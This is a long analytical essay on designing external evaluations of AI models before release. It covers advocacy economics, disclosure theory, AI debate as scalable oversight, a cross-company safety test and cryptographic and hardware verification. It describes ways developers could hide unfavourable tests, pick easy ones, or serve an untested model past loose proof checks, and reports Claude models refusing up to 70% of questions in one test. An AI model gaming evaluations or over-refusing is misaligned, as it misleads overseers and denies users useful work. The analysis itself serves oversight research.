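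| Arrangement | Periods needed | Share of existing evidence found | Expected pay, both advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both search for two periods and reveal findings at once | 2 | 75% | 9.33 |
| Both search for two periods and reveal findings at the end | 2 | 75% | 4.20 |
| One searches for two periods, then the other does | 4 | 75% | 4.20 |
| One searches for one period, then the other does | 2 | 50% | 2.00 |

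Taking turns saves money because the decision-maker can set the second advocate's reward after seeing the first advocate's result. The second advocate is rewarded for returning the decision to the status quo if the first found evidence, and for moving it in the opposite direction from the one the first argued for if the first found nothing. However, taking turns makes either the decision slower or the search less thorough. It saves nothing in the original one-period model, where the two advocates are already paid no more than is needed to compensate them for their effort.

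Beniers and colleagues recommend taking turns, but their formulas show that sealed reports save just as much without the delay. Neither advocate would know whether the other had succeeded, so neither would have a reason to stop early. Sealed reports could suit AI companies, which often give outside testers only a few days. But both sides would have to stay silent until the deadline, and a critic who had found something alarming might prefer to publish it.

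The order of investigation can also save effort if there are only two options. Beniers and colleagues describe earlier work by Rotemberg and Saloner on a firm that leans towards extending its existing production. The firm asks its sales department for evidence in favour of a new product, and the production department investigates only if the sales department finds some. Under a policy of releasing models by default, critics would go first, and the developer would need to reply only if the critics found a danger.

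Having partisans report in sequence may also make collusion harder. In *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, Vaccari (2022) considers informed agents who can agree on their strategies before anyone consults them. Under his assumptions, the only efficient arrangement is "public advocacy", in which agents with opposed interests report openly, one after the other. Because his agents are already informed, the result concerns honest reporting and does not show that they would make the effort to investigate.

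### The cost of doing the work twice

The two advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model look for different things, so they never repeat each other's work. Two teams testing the same AI model would repeat some work, because both would have to negotiate access, learn how the model behaves and build tools to test it. Suppose this preparation costs each team F. The advocates' combined expected pay rises to 2 + 2F, while the single assessor's pay stays at 3.5 as long as F is below 1.5, because the rent covers the preparation. The advocates are cheaper only if F is below 0.75, or three quarters of the cost of a search.

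Preparation also uses skilled labour, whereas the rent only moves money from the payer to the assessor. When x is below one half, both arrangements produce the same searches and decisions, but two teams use more resources. People who can test frontier models are scarce, so this counts against advocacy even if it saves the payer money.

Duplicated work matters most when evidence is easy to find. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, finds that two agents always cost more than one as the chance of discovery approaches certainty, because the second mostly repeats the first one's work, but that a single agent costs more when the chance is one half.

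Giuliana Palumbo's paper is also unusual in allowing the decision-maker to be biased, as a developer may be. One way to control such a decision-maker is to let them decide freely but have the opposed parties gather the evidence, so that someone always has a reason to object to an abusive decision. However, the parties will hide unfavourable evidence. The alternative is to impose a rigid rule and have a neutral agent investigate. The agent reports truthfully, but the rule may not make full use of the findings. Palumbo finds that using opposed parties works better when evidence is easy to discover, which leaves little scope for manipulation, and that the neutral agent and rigid rule work better when it is hard to discover.

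Dangerous abilities in AI models can be hard to find, which favours a neutral assessor and a rule fixed in advance, such as a list of abilities that would block release. A system of two opposed partisans also relies on a higher authority that can overturn an abusive decision once one of them has exposed it. If the developer alone controls the release, a critic who exposes a bad decision has nobody to appeal to.

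Some duplication of effort may be worthwhile. In *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems* (2004), Palumbo argues that opposed advocates monitor each other and so have less scope to manipulate information. She prefers this to fining people caught manipulating evidence or setting up a separate agency to monitor a nonpartisan investigator.

Comparing two partisans with one assessor can mislead if the partisans also run more tests. Kamenica cites a 1998 result by Hyun Song Shin that two adversaries with independent, verifiable information always reveal more than a decision-maker would learn from directly observing one piece of information. This result compares two investigations with one. When both systems run two tests, as in Kim's trial model, the impartial system is more accurate.

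### A developer against a small critic

Advocates can correct each other only if both can investigate. Suppose evidence for and against release is equally common, but the developer's searches succeed with probability 0.3 and the critic's with probability 0.1. The model gets a full release 27% of the time and a refusal 7% of the time. If the critic's searches also succeeded with probability 0.3, each figure would be 21%. A decision-maker who knows about the imbalance can give less weight to the critic's silence, but still lacks the evidence that a stronger critic would have found.

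A payer could in principle compensate for the imbalance, but would have to pay the critic 14.3 for each refusal and the developer's advocate 3.7 for each full release. Both would still have an expected pay of 1, because the critic would win so rarely. Critics without such a payer will often decide that the search is not worthwhile.

The stronger side may also investigate more when its opponent is weak. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, models two adversaries who pay to gather public information and influence a decision-maker. If one adversary's costs rise, it gathers less evidence and the other gathers more. In a laboratory test, participants behaved much as the theory predicted, with mistakes in about 15% of cases. Neither side in the study can hide an unwelcome result because the information is public, whereas a developer could hide the results of its private tests.

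Adding an opponent may even reduce total investigation. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study experts who can hide what they find and whose rewards the decision-maker cannot set in advance. If each expert's gain rises in proportion to the decision-maker's belief in their side, each investigates less when the other investigates more. The decision-maker may then do better with one biased expert than with two opposed ones. This problem does not arise in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, because the decision-maker can promise wages high enough to keep both advocates investigating.

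*Three Stories on Influence* (Herlem, 2017) compares two opposed advocates, each informed about one aspect of a decision, with a single partisan who reports on both. The advocates produce better results if one aspect is much more uncertain than the other, although this inequality biases the decision. Release decisions may meet this condition, since developers can often measure a model's usefulness more easily than its potential for catastrophe. But the single assessor in this comparison is partisan, and an impartial one might do better than either the partisan or the advocates.

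An institution can respond to unequal resources by guaranteeing each side the same opportunity to be heard. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models an institution that divides exposure between two advocates. In one of its examples, equal exposure leads to the correct decision when the pool of evidence is very large, even though one side discloses less. But an equal hearing helps only those with evidence to present, and critics who cannot use a model before its release have little. Early access may therefore help them more than money or publicity.

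### Debates between AI models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested advocacy with language models as the advocates. Two models argued over several rounds for different answers to a question about a story. They could read the story, but the judge, either a person or a weaker model, could not. The debaters could support their claims with quotations, which a program checked against the text. The researchers also swapped the answers between the debaters so that a judge's preference for one position would not decide the result.

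Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, by selecting the best of several draft arguments or revising a draft in response to criticism. This made judges more accurate, which suggests that defending the true answer is a bigger advantage for more skilled debaters.

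Comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a single persuader argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, is more useful for deciding between one partisan and two. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) used people as the debaters and consultants in a similar reading task. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had an equal chance of defending the right or the wrong answer. Debate also beat a judge working alone when only the debaters could read the relevant text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

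*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), a follow-up, used disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change instead of stories. Human judges, some of whom began with strong beliefs, were again more accurate after hearing two opposed AI advisers than after hearing one.

These experiments tested question answering, not decisions to release a model. Most of the questions had a known correct answer, and the debaters in the reading tasks were given the whole text. The experiments therefore tested whether opposition helps a judge weigh arguments, but not whether it motivates anyone to search for evidence, as it does in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. The single consultant was also a partisan. An honest adviser who had read the story would have given the judge the right answer, so the results offer no reason to prefer two partisans to a competent impartial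 assessor.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The closest thing to advocacy in the assessment of real AI models was an exchange between two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2025, they published parallel reports, titled *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, on safety tests each had run on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so the tests could run.

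Each report criticized the other company's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test for invented facts, which kept their errors low but made them less useful. Both reports also included favorable findings that an advocate who wanted only to damage a rival would have left out. Anthropic judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most of its tests, and OpenAI praised the Claude models for following the developer's rules when a user's instructions conflicted with them.

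The exchange differed from advocacy in other ways. All the models were already on sale, so neither report could affect the original decision to release them. Each company assessed a different set of models, so the two were not arguing opposite sides of one case. No third party compared a critic's findings with a developer's reply and then made a decision.

It is also unclear how strongly the two companies' interests conflict. A company may gain customers if a rival has to delay a model, but some of those customers will go to other competitors. If the rival retaliates with a harsh report, only the company that started the quarrel is harmed. Both companies would also suffer if alarming findings led to stricter regulation or made customers wary of AI. And because they build similar systems, a test that embarrasses one may later embarrass the other. These shared interests give both companies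 a reason to be lenient, which grows stronger if they expect to test each other repeatedly.

The candid findings of 2025 are some evidence against outright collusion, but the companies risked little by being candid when no release was at stake. An exchange before release would be a harder test, because a finding could cost the rival months of revenue. The companies could make retaliation harder by involving more competitors and assigning assessors by lot, so that a company would rarely be the next to assess its own assessor. They would still share an interest in avoiding regulation, which a campaigner or a government institute would be less likely to have.

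## When can a partisan's evidence be trusted?

Partisans who cannot fake evidence can still hide it, which is why two litigants in Kim's trial model produce less accurate verdicts than a judge who consults two experts. But hiding a result helps a partisan only if the decision-maker fails to guess what it was. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argue that under certain conditions a rational decision-maker always guesses correctly, so a partisan may as well disclose everything. Both wrote about sellers and buyers, but their reasoning also applies to a developer that wants its model released.

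### Why silence can give a secret away

Sanford Grossman gives the example of a seller whose box holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as they like about the number but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A seller who promises at least six must have exactly six, since one with seven would have said "at least seven".

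The same steps work for a test with three possible results: evidence of safety, no clear finding, and evidence of danger. In the release example, the prior probability of safety is 0.6, the test yields evidence 70% of the time, and that evidence is right 80% of the time. The three results then put the probability of safety at 0.86, 0.60 and 0.27. The developer wants the decision-maker to think the model is as safe as possible. Everyone knows that the developer has run the test, and the developer can prove whichever result it got.

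1. If all developers stayed silent, silence would carry no information and the decision-maker would stay at 0.60. A developer with evidence of safety does better by showing it and reaching 0.86.
2. Silence now comes only from developers with no clear finding or with evidence of danger, and the probability of safety after silence falls to 0.43. A developer with no clear finding does better by proving that and returning to 0.60.
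3. Only developers with evidence of danger are still silent. The decision-maker puts the probability of safety at 0.27, exactly where the evidence itself would have put it, so hiding it gains nothing.

Economists call this process unravelling, and Paul Milgrom's proof of it covers any number of results. A partisan would rather disclose everything than leave the decision-maker more pessimistic than the whole truth warrants, so the decision-maker is never too pessimistic. If the decision-maker also reasons correctly, their errors average out to zero, so being too optimistic about some results would require being too pessimistic about others. Since they are never too pessimistic, they must be right every time. On this argument, a law against lying achieves as much as a law that compels disclosure.

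### What a second informed party adds

Unravelling requires the decision-maker to know what evidence could exist and what the partisan wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between interested parties can make up for a lack of such knowledge. They find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally enough when the decision-maker is neither. But the published version (1986) adds that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication.

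Suppose that a developer and a campaigner both hold the same test result, and that the decision-maker draws no conclusion from silence. The developer will show the result if it would make the decision-maker more optimistic, and the campaigner will show it if it would make them more pessimistic. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow state that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

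Release decisions often do not meet this condition, because critics may lack access to the model and rival developers may also want to hide a finding that would bring stricter regulation.

### When there may be nothing to hide

Even a sophisticated decision-maker can go wrong if the partisan may have no evidence. Kim (2016), in *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test*, points out that full disclosure depends on the assumption that the informed party always has some information. A developer whose test yielded nothing usually cannot prove that it isn't hiding other results. In the three-step example, the unravelling then stops after the first step. Developers with evidence of safety show it, and everyone else stays silent.

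The decision-maker can still work out what silence implies. If the model is safe, the developer is silent when the test yields nothing (0.3) or wrongly shows danger (0.7 × 0.2), a total of 0.44. If the model is unsafe, the developer is silent when the test yields nothing (0.3) or correctly shows danger (0.7 × 0.8), a total of 0.86. The probability that a silent developer's model is safe is therefore

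(0.6 × 0.44) / (0.6 × 0.44 + 0.4 × 0.86) = 0.43.

A decision-maker who releases a model only if it is more likely safe than not will withhold this one. Suppose instead that the test yields evidence only 30% of the time. The chance of silence rises to 0.76 for a safe model and 0.94 for an unsafe one. Because these chances are so close, silence lowers the probability of safety only to 0.55, and the decision-maker releases the model. Silence leads the decision-maker to withhold the model only if the test yields evidence at least half the time.

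| How often the test yields evidence | Probability of safety after silence | Decision after silence | Share of silent developers hiding evidence of danger | Errors if developers show only good results | Errors if developers show everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | Release | 5% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.55 | Release | 16% | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 70% | 0.43 | Withhold | 51% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
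| 90% | 0.34 | Withhold | 80% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.27 | Withhold | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Weak tests therefore protect silent developers. When tests yield evidence 30% of the time, about one silent developer in six is hiding evidence of danger, but "we found nothing" is plausible enough that all silent developers get their models released. The error rate is 0.40, the same as with no test.

A developer that cared only about release would prefer a weak test, as long as everyone knew it was weak. Its model is always released with a 30% test, but with a 70% test it is released only when the developer can show evidence of safety, which happens 39% of the time. Short testing periods and restricted access both make evidence less likely. SecureBio's shortened test of OpenAI's Astra would have had this effect whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

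Many tests of AI models pose a harder problem, because they can prove danger but not safety. A developer that runs only such tests and hides any danger they reveal is silent whether or not its model is safe, so its silence carries no information. The decision-maker stays at 0.60 however good the tests are.

Milgrom recognised that his result depends on buyers being able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer that could prove this would sometimes benefit. With the 70% test, a developer that could show its test had found nothing would return to 0.60 and get its model released. Its overall chance of release would rise from 39% to 69%. An honest developer therefore has a selfish reason to want a complete record of its tests that outsiders can check, but only if it arranges the record before it knows the results.

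### Picking the result, or picking the test

A decision-maker may see a genuine result without knowing how many others the developer could have shown. Milgrom considers a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who has time for only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This assumption protects the buyer only if the buyer knows how much data the salesman has.

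Suppose a developer shows one favourable result from a test that always yields evidence and is right 80% of the time. If the developer ran one test, the probability that the model is safe is 0.86. If it ran five independent tests and picked a favourable one, the probability is 0.69, because an unsafe model passes at least one of the five about two thirds of the time. With ten tests it is 0.63, barely above the decision-maker's initial estimate. The result is equally genuine in all three cases, and anyone who repeats the test can confirm it. A company can select results in the same way by trying several private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best score, or by using several assessors and naming only one.

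The developer can also choose a test that its model is likely to pass and then report the result in full. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show how much this choice can help, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Incriminating evidence then raises the probability of guilt to 0.5, and the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

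To apply this to a release decision, suppose the decision-maker considers releasing an unsafe model four times as bad as refusing a safe one, and so releases a model only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. A test that is right 80% of the time passes 56% of models. The developer would get more models released with a test that passes every safe model and 37.5% of unsafe ones, perhaps because it leaves out the most skilful attacks. A model that passed would then be exactly 80% likely to be safe, so the decision-maker would release 75% of models, and one in five of those released would be unsafe.

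The decision-maker in this example knows how easy the test is, so the developer has not deceived anyone. But the developer gets all the benefit of testing, because the decision-maker does no better than if it refused every model. The outcome is worse if the decision-maker mistakes an easy test for a demanding one. A test that every model passes leaves the probability of safety at 0.6, but a decision-maker who mistook it for the 80% test would put that probability at 0.86 after a pass. To discover the mistake, the decision-maker would have to examine the test itself, not just confirm that the model passed.

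### Measures that only the developer knows about

People can infer something from a missing result only if they know that such a result could exist. *Strategic Argumentation*, a study of persuasion without lying, gives the example of a patient who does not know which factors matter in choosing a treatment and relies on a doctor who may profit from one of the options. AI developers may likewise have internal measures of their models that outsiders do not know about.

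Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, ask when someone under evaluation would volunteer a measure that the evaluator doesn't know about. In their model, an evaluator pays an agent to do a task without knowing what it will cost the agent. The agent knows of a measure that tracks this cost. Before learning the measure's value for the task, the agent decides whether to reveal that the measure exists. If it does, the evaluator can check the value and set the price accordingly. The agent cannot lie or disclose only the convenient values.

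Suppose that a finished task is worth 11 to the evaluator and costs the agent 2, 4, 8 or 9 with equal probability. The agent refuses any task that costs it more than the price.

| Measure the agent reveals | Prices the evaluator sets | Agent's average profit | Evaluator's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| One that separates the two costliest tasks | 9 for those, 4 for the rest | 0.75 | 4.5 |
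| One that identifies the cheapest task | 2 for that, 4 for the rest | 0 | 4.0 |

The evaluator gains from either measure, but the agent gains only from the one that shows when a task is unusually hard. Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally. In one of their examples, a university would willingly tell a government funder how many low-income students it enrols but would prefer not to disclose the private donations it expects. They also find that the agent may prefer to reveal a measure with noise added, and that this can leave both sides better off than if the agent concealed it.

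The model is about payment for a task, so it applies to AI regulation only by analogy. A developer might volunteer a measure that shows why a safeguard is expensive, hoping for more time or a lighter requirement. It would have less reason to volunteer one showing that it could afford stricter safeguards. In this setting, an evaluator who is not told about a measure cannot become suspicious, because they do not know it exists. An embedded assessor might learn of it by working alongside the staff who use it.

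### Credulous readers and unverifiable claims

Some decision-makers and customers infer nothing from a developer's silence. If the decision-maker in the main example keeps its belief at 0.60 when the developer says nothing, it approves every model for release, even with the 70% test. The error rate rises from 0.32 to 0.40, so the developer's test is again worthless to the decision-maker.

A mixed audience may also discourage a company from mentioning a risk at all. Li, Peitz and Zhao study a firm whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient that some consumers have never heard of. The firm can stay silent, say that the ingredient may carry a risk, or reveal the exact level. It is more likely to advertise the information when its product is better and when more consumers already know about the risk, since the advertisement then alerts fewer people who did not. By the same logic, a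 developer that publishes a reassuring biological weapons test could lose some customers who had never thought about the danger. Public discussion of a risk would then make disclosure more attractive, even before any law required it.

If nobody can check a claim, the disclosure argument does not apply. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. Some true claims are too complicated to convey, because a listener might need four years of medical training to understand a contribution to ulcer research. He suggests that in such cases a seller can offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a breakdown. Poor-quality cars break down more often, so full cover costs their makers more, and buyers treat anything less as a bad sign.

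A developer could offer something similar by promising to compensate anyone its model harms. The promise would be most convincing for frequent, traceable failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It would give little assurance about catastrophes, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns.

### Questioning a partisan

In court, the other side can question a partisan's witness, so the court does not have to accept the evidence as presented. The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, find that cross-examination by itself can make decisions less accurate.

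In one model, two opposed parties search for evidence, which may consist of one piece or two. The second piece, if it exists, is conclusive. A party who finds a favourable first piece and an unfavourable second piece will show only the first. An opponent who has not found the evidence can still question the witness to suggest that something is missing. Selective witnesses fail this questioning more often than honest ones, but honest ones sometimes fail too. The witness's own side may then be allowed to ask further questions, known as re-examination, to restore the witness's credibility.

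One of the numerical examples gives these results, with the burden of proof on the party whose witness faces the questions.

| Procedure | Party with the burden finds the evidence | Opponent finds the evidence | Honest witnesses who fail | Selective witnesses who fail | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
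| Cross-examination and re-examination | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

A cross-examiner, like the prosecutor who picks the investigation, chooses questions that make the witness fail as often as possible while keeping a failure just credible enough to change the decision. For a given amount of evidence, this reduces mistakes in favour of one side but increases mistakes in favour of the other. Both sides also investigate less, because the party with the burden of proof is less likely to win with what it finds, and its opponent can attack the witness instead of looking for evidence.

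Re-examination exposes the unfair questions and makes honest witnesses much less likely to fail, but its benefit is small in this example. In a second example, accuracy is still lower with both kinds of questioning (76.0%) than with none. Fluet and Lanzi show that a neutral examiner with access to the same questions would do as well as the two partisans together.

The equivalent for an AI release would be to let critics question the developer about missing tests and let the developer answer before the decision. Without that right of reply, critics could make an ordinary gap in the records look like a cover-up, and the developer would have less reason to run tests it must then defend. A regulator could also collect the critics' questions and ask the developer the most useful ones. A similar proposal for American campus hearings on sexual assault would have the accused submit questions to a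 neutral examiner.

### Experts appointed by the court

A court can also consult its own expert. According to Deftos in *Expert Witnesses*, federal judges did this in the litigation over silicone breast implants, convening panels of scientists to review the evidence on implants and systemic disease. The panels found no evidence of a link. A neutral expert can correct the false impression of balance that two partisans create. Kim quotes an example from a 2012 article by Haw, in which 99 experts in 100 agree but the court sees an even split because each side calls one witness.

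The drawback is that the parties may gather less evidence themselves. Kim and Koh (2018), in *Court-Appointed Experts and Accuracy in Adversarial Litigation*, find that such experts give judges more information overall and reduce errors, but weaken the litigants' incentive to supply expert evidence. In the running example, with the 70% test and the burden of proof on the developer, the developer's own test is worth 0.392 to it. If an impartial assessor always runs an equally good test, the developer's test matters only when the impartial one yields nothing or shows danger, and its value halves to 0.196. A developer whose test costs 0.2 would then stop testing. The decision-maker would still be better off, since the error rate is 0.26 with the impartial test alone and 0.32 with the developer's alone.

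Kim and Yoon (2019), in *Adversarial Bias and Court-Appointed Experts in Litigation*, find a second side effect: litigants choose biased experts more often when the judge also consults a neutral one, although the judge still makes fewer mistakes.

How much a hired expert's bias matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. Kim shows that a litigant with the burden gains nothing by hiring an expert who hides unfavourable evidence instead of an honest one, because the expert cannot invent favourable evidence and the litigant loses without it. In the example, a developer with the burden gets evidence of safety 39% of the time from either kind of assessor. A biased assessor helps the developer when the default favours the developer, because the assessor can withhold evidence of danger that would have stopped the release.

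American judges rarely appoint experts, partly out of concern for the adversarial process. A report by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, also lists difficulty finding a suitable expert, difficulty securing payment, and judges realising too late that they need one. A regulator that wanted its own assessor for a frontier model could face all three problems, particularly the last if it learned of the model only days before the planned release.

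## What can outsiders verify about a model evaluation?

Outsiders may be able to check some of the claims in a published evaluation of an AI model but not others, whereas disclosure theory usually treats a finding as either checkable or not. Suppose an assessor reports that a model solved 24 of 200 hacking tasks, or 12%. The developer has said it will withhold any model that solves 20% or more, so it releases this one. That decision depends on seven claims.

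| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor tested the model named in the report | A record linking the exact model file to the test | Developer |
| The public gets the same model | The same file, instructions and safeguards on the servers that customers use | Developer or its cloud provider |
| The assessor used the tasks and prompts described | Task files and full transcripts | Assessor, and the developer if its servers logged the questions |
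| The assessor tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities | Records of attempts, time, tools and access, and the results of other skilled testers | Assessor for the records, nobody for the best possible attempt |
| The score follows from the answers | Transcripts, scoring rules and graders' notes | Assessor |
| The report leaves out no relevant runs | A complete log, including abandoned runs | Developer and assessor, each for their own runs |
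| The conclusion follows | The reasoning that links the tasks to real harm, and knowledge of likely attackers | Scattered, and partly unknown |

Small settings, such as a limit on answer length, can change a score, and a reader who sees only a percentage cannot know which limit applied. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) gave school maths problems to several versions of the Qwen3 models. The models sometimes reasoned at such length that they passed a limit of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) before reaching the final number. With that limit, the score would mostly have measured how often each version reasoned at length, so Solberg raised the limit to 1,024 tokens.

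### Transcripts and repeat runs

With full transcripts and the scoring rules, an outsider can mark the answers again and check whether 24 is the right count. But they cannot tell from the transcripts alone which model produced them, or whether someone edited them or left some out. Transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities may also contain instructions that nobody should publish.

An outsider with access to the model can rerun the tasks, but the answers will rarely match word for word. Models usually choose words partly at random. Solberg adds that rounding differs with the software and with the number of requests a computer handles together, and that one changed word alters everything after it. A repeat run can therefore confirm a success rate, within a margin for chance, but not an individual transcript.

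A provider can make re-runs more exact by storing a compact summary of the model's internal values as it answers. A checker feeds the same text through the same model, recomputes those values and looks for a close match. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) needs only 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens and reports no errors in its experiments. But the checker must have the model, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of a closed model have neither its weights (the numbers it learned in training) nor its hidden instructions. This method would be more useful to a regulator with its own copy than to the public.

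### Fingerprints of models and tests

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, or fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one. A developer can publish its model's fingerprint before testing without revealing the model, and an assessor can do the same with a set of questions. If either later shows the file to a referee, the referee can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the file hasn't changed. Cryptographers call this a commitment, but it doesn't commit anyone to using the file in a particular way.

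A fingerprint does not show that anyone ran the file. A developer could register one model and connect the assessor to another, or register five and report only the one that did well. A mismatch can also have an innocent cause, because even a tiny fix after testing gives the released model a new fingerprint. Outsiders then know that the two models differ, but not whether the difference matters.

### Records signed by secure hardware

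A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer whose memory the computer's owner cannot read or change. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to tie a test result to a particular model:

1. The sealed area starts with software that anyone can inspect, and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a record of both.
2. The developer and the assessor check this record. The developer then sends in its encrypted model, and the assessor sends in an encrypted test program and questions.
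3. The program runs the test and releases one overall result. The hardware signs a record of that result with the fingerprints of the model, program and questions, and the record goes into a public log.
4. When the model enters service, another sealed area confirms that its fingerprint matches the tested one. It can attach a signed record to every answer a customer receives.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the three checks that a recipient of such a record makes. The signature must trace back to the hardware manufacturer, the software's fingerprint must match an approved version, and the record must include a new number that the recipient chose, so that nobody can present an old record as new.

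Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Running it in the sealed area cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the sealed area and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. The sealed area was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip, which is the usual way to run the model. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, while the uncompressed model on the graphics chip answered 58.9%. Other settings caused part of that gap, but it shows that a compressed model's score is only a rough guide to the original's.

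They expect secure graphics chips to cut the overhead to about five times. In 2025 those chips could not yet protect a model spread across several of them, which is how companies run the largest models. Commercial use has since begun. Kemal Bicakci describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in secure hardware and lets outsiders verify which version is approved.

Users of these records must trust the hardware manufacturer, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Running the test on rival manufacturers' hardware makes a false result harder to produce, but also creates more places where the model or the questions could leak.

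The log covers only runs inside the sealed area. A developer with an ordinary copy of its model can test it elsewhere and leave no trace. For those runs, outsiders may have only staff accounts and a formal company statement confirming them.

### Mathematical proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a particular result without revealing the secret data that went into it. To prove a test score, a developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It then runs the model on each question and records the intermediate values. If the arithmetic is correct, those values satisfy certain equations, and the proof tests random combinations of the equations. A false value would almost certainly make one of these tests fail. The developer cannot pick convenient combinations, because a hash of its records determines them. Another proof can cover the marking if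 the marking follows a fixed rule, such as comparing each answer with a key.

These proofs now take much less compute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published in March 2026, gives figures for zkLLM, an earlier system. Solberg reports figures for Sable and for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The hardware differs, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Model and parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
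|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for sampled parts of the computation | 8 MB | Intended, but part of the proof of secrecy is unfinished |

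Solberg puts the cost of proving 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents. Proving 200 answers of that length would cost about $13, which most assessors could afford, and occupy one graphics chip for five hours. Hacking tasks that take a model hours produce far more text, and the longest sequence Solberg proves has 16,384 tokens. Proving longer tasks may become feasible, since Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) report in *zkAgent* proving a complete session with a coding assistant in about 100 seconds.

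Sable reveals some internal values with every proof, and about 19,000 proofs would expose the weights. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single token that follows a passage. Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time and scores 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with the original's 83.2%. Outsiders therefore can't be certain that what is proved also holds for the public model unless the developer serves customers the whole-number version too.

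To save time, Liang Song's system checks only random samples of the ordinary arithmetic, and it accepts results within a tolerance. Under the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every response, and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth means the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed these limits to catch companies that save money by serving a cheaper model. They are too loose for a safety test, in which changing a few words can turn a dangerous answer into a refusal.

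*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that also uses spot checks but needs less computation. On the same 7-billion-parameter model, the checker needs 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. But the proof is about 3.4 MB and includes some of the model's weights, which a developer that keeps its weights private may not want to share.

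### Is the public getting the tested model?

A developer may be tempted to have one version tested and sell another. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that the version that does best in an audit may not be the one customers like most. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the same problem for customers, who may receive a smaller model, a model from another family or a modified copy of the one they chose.

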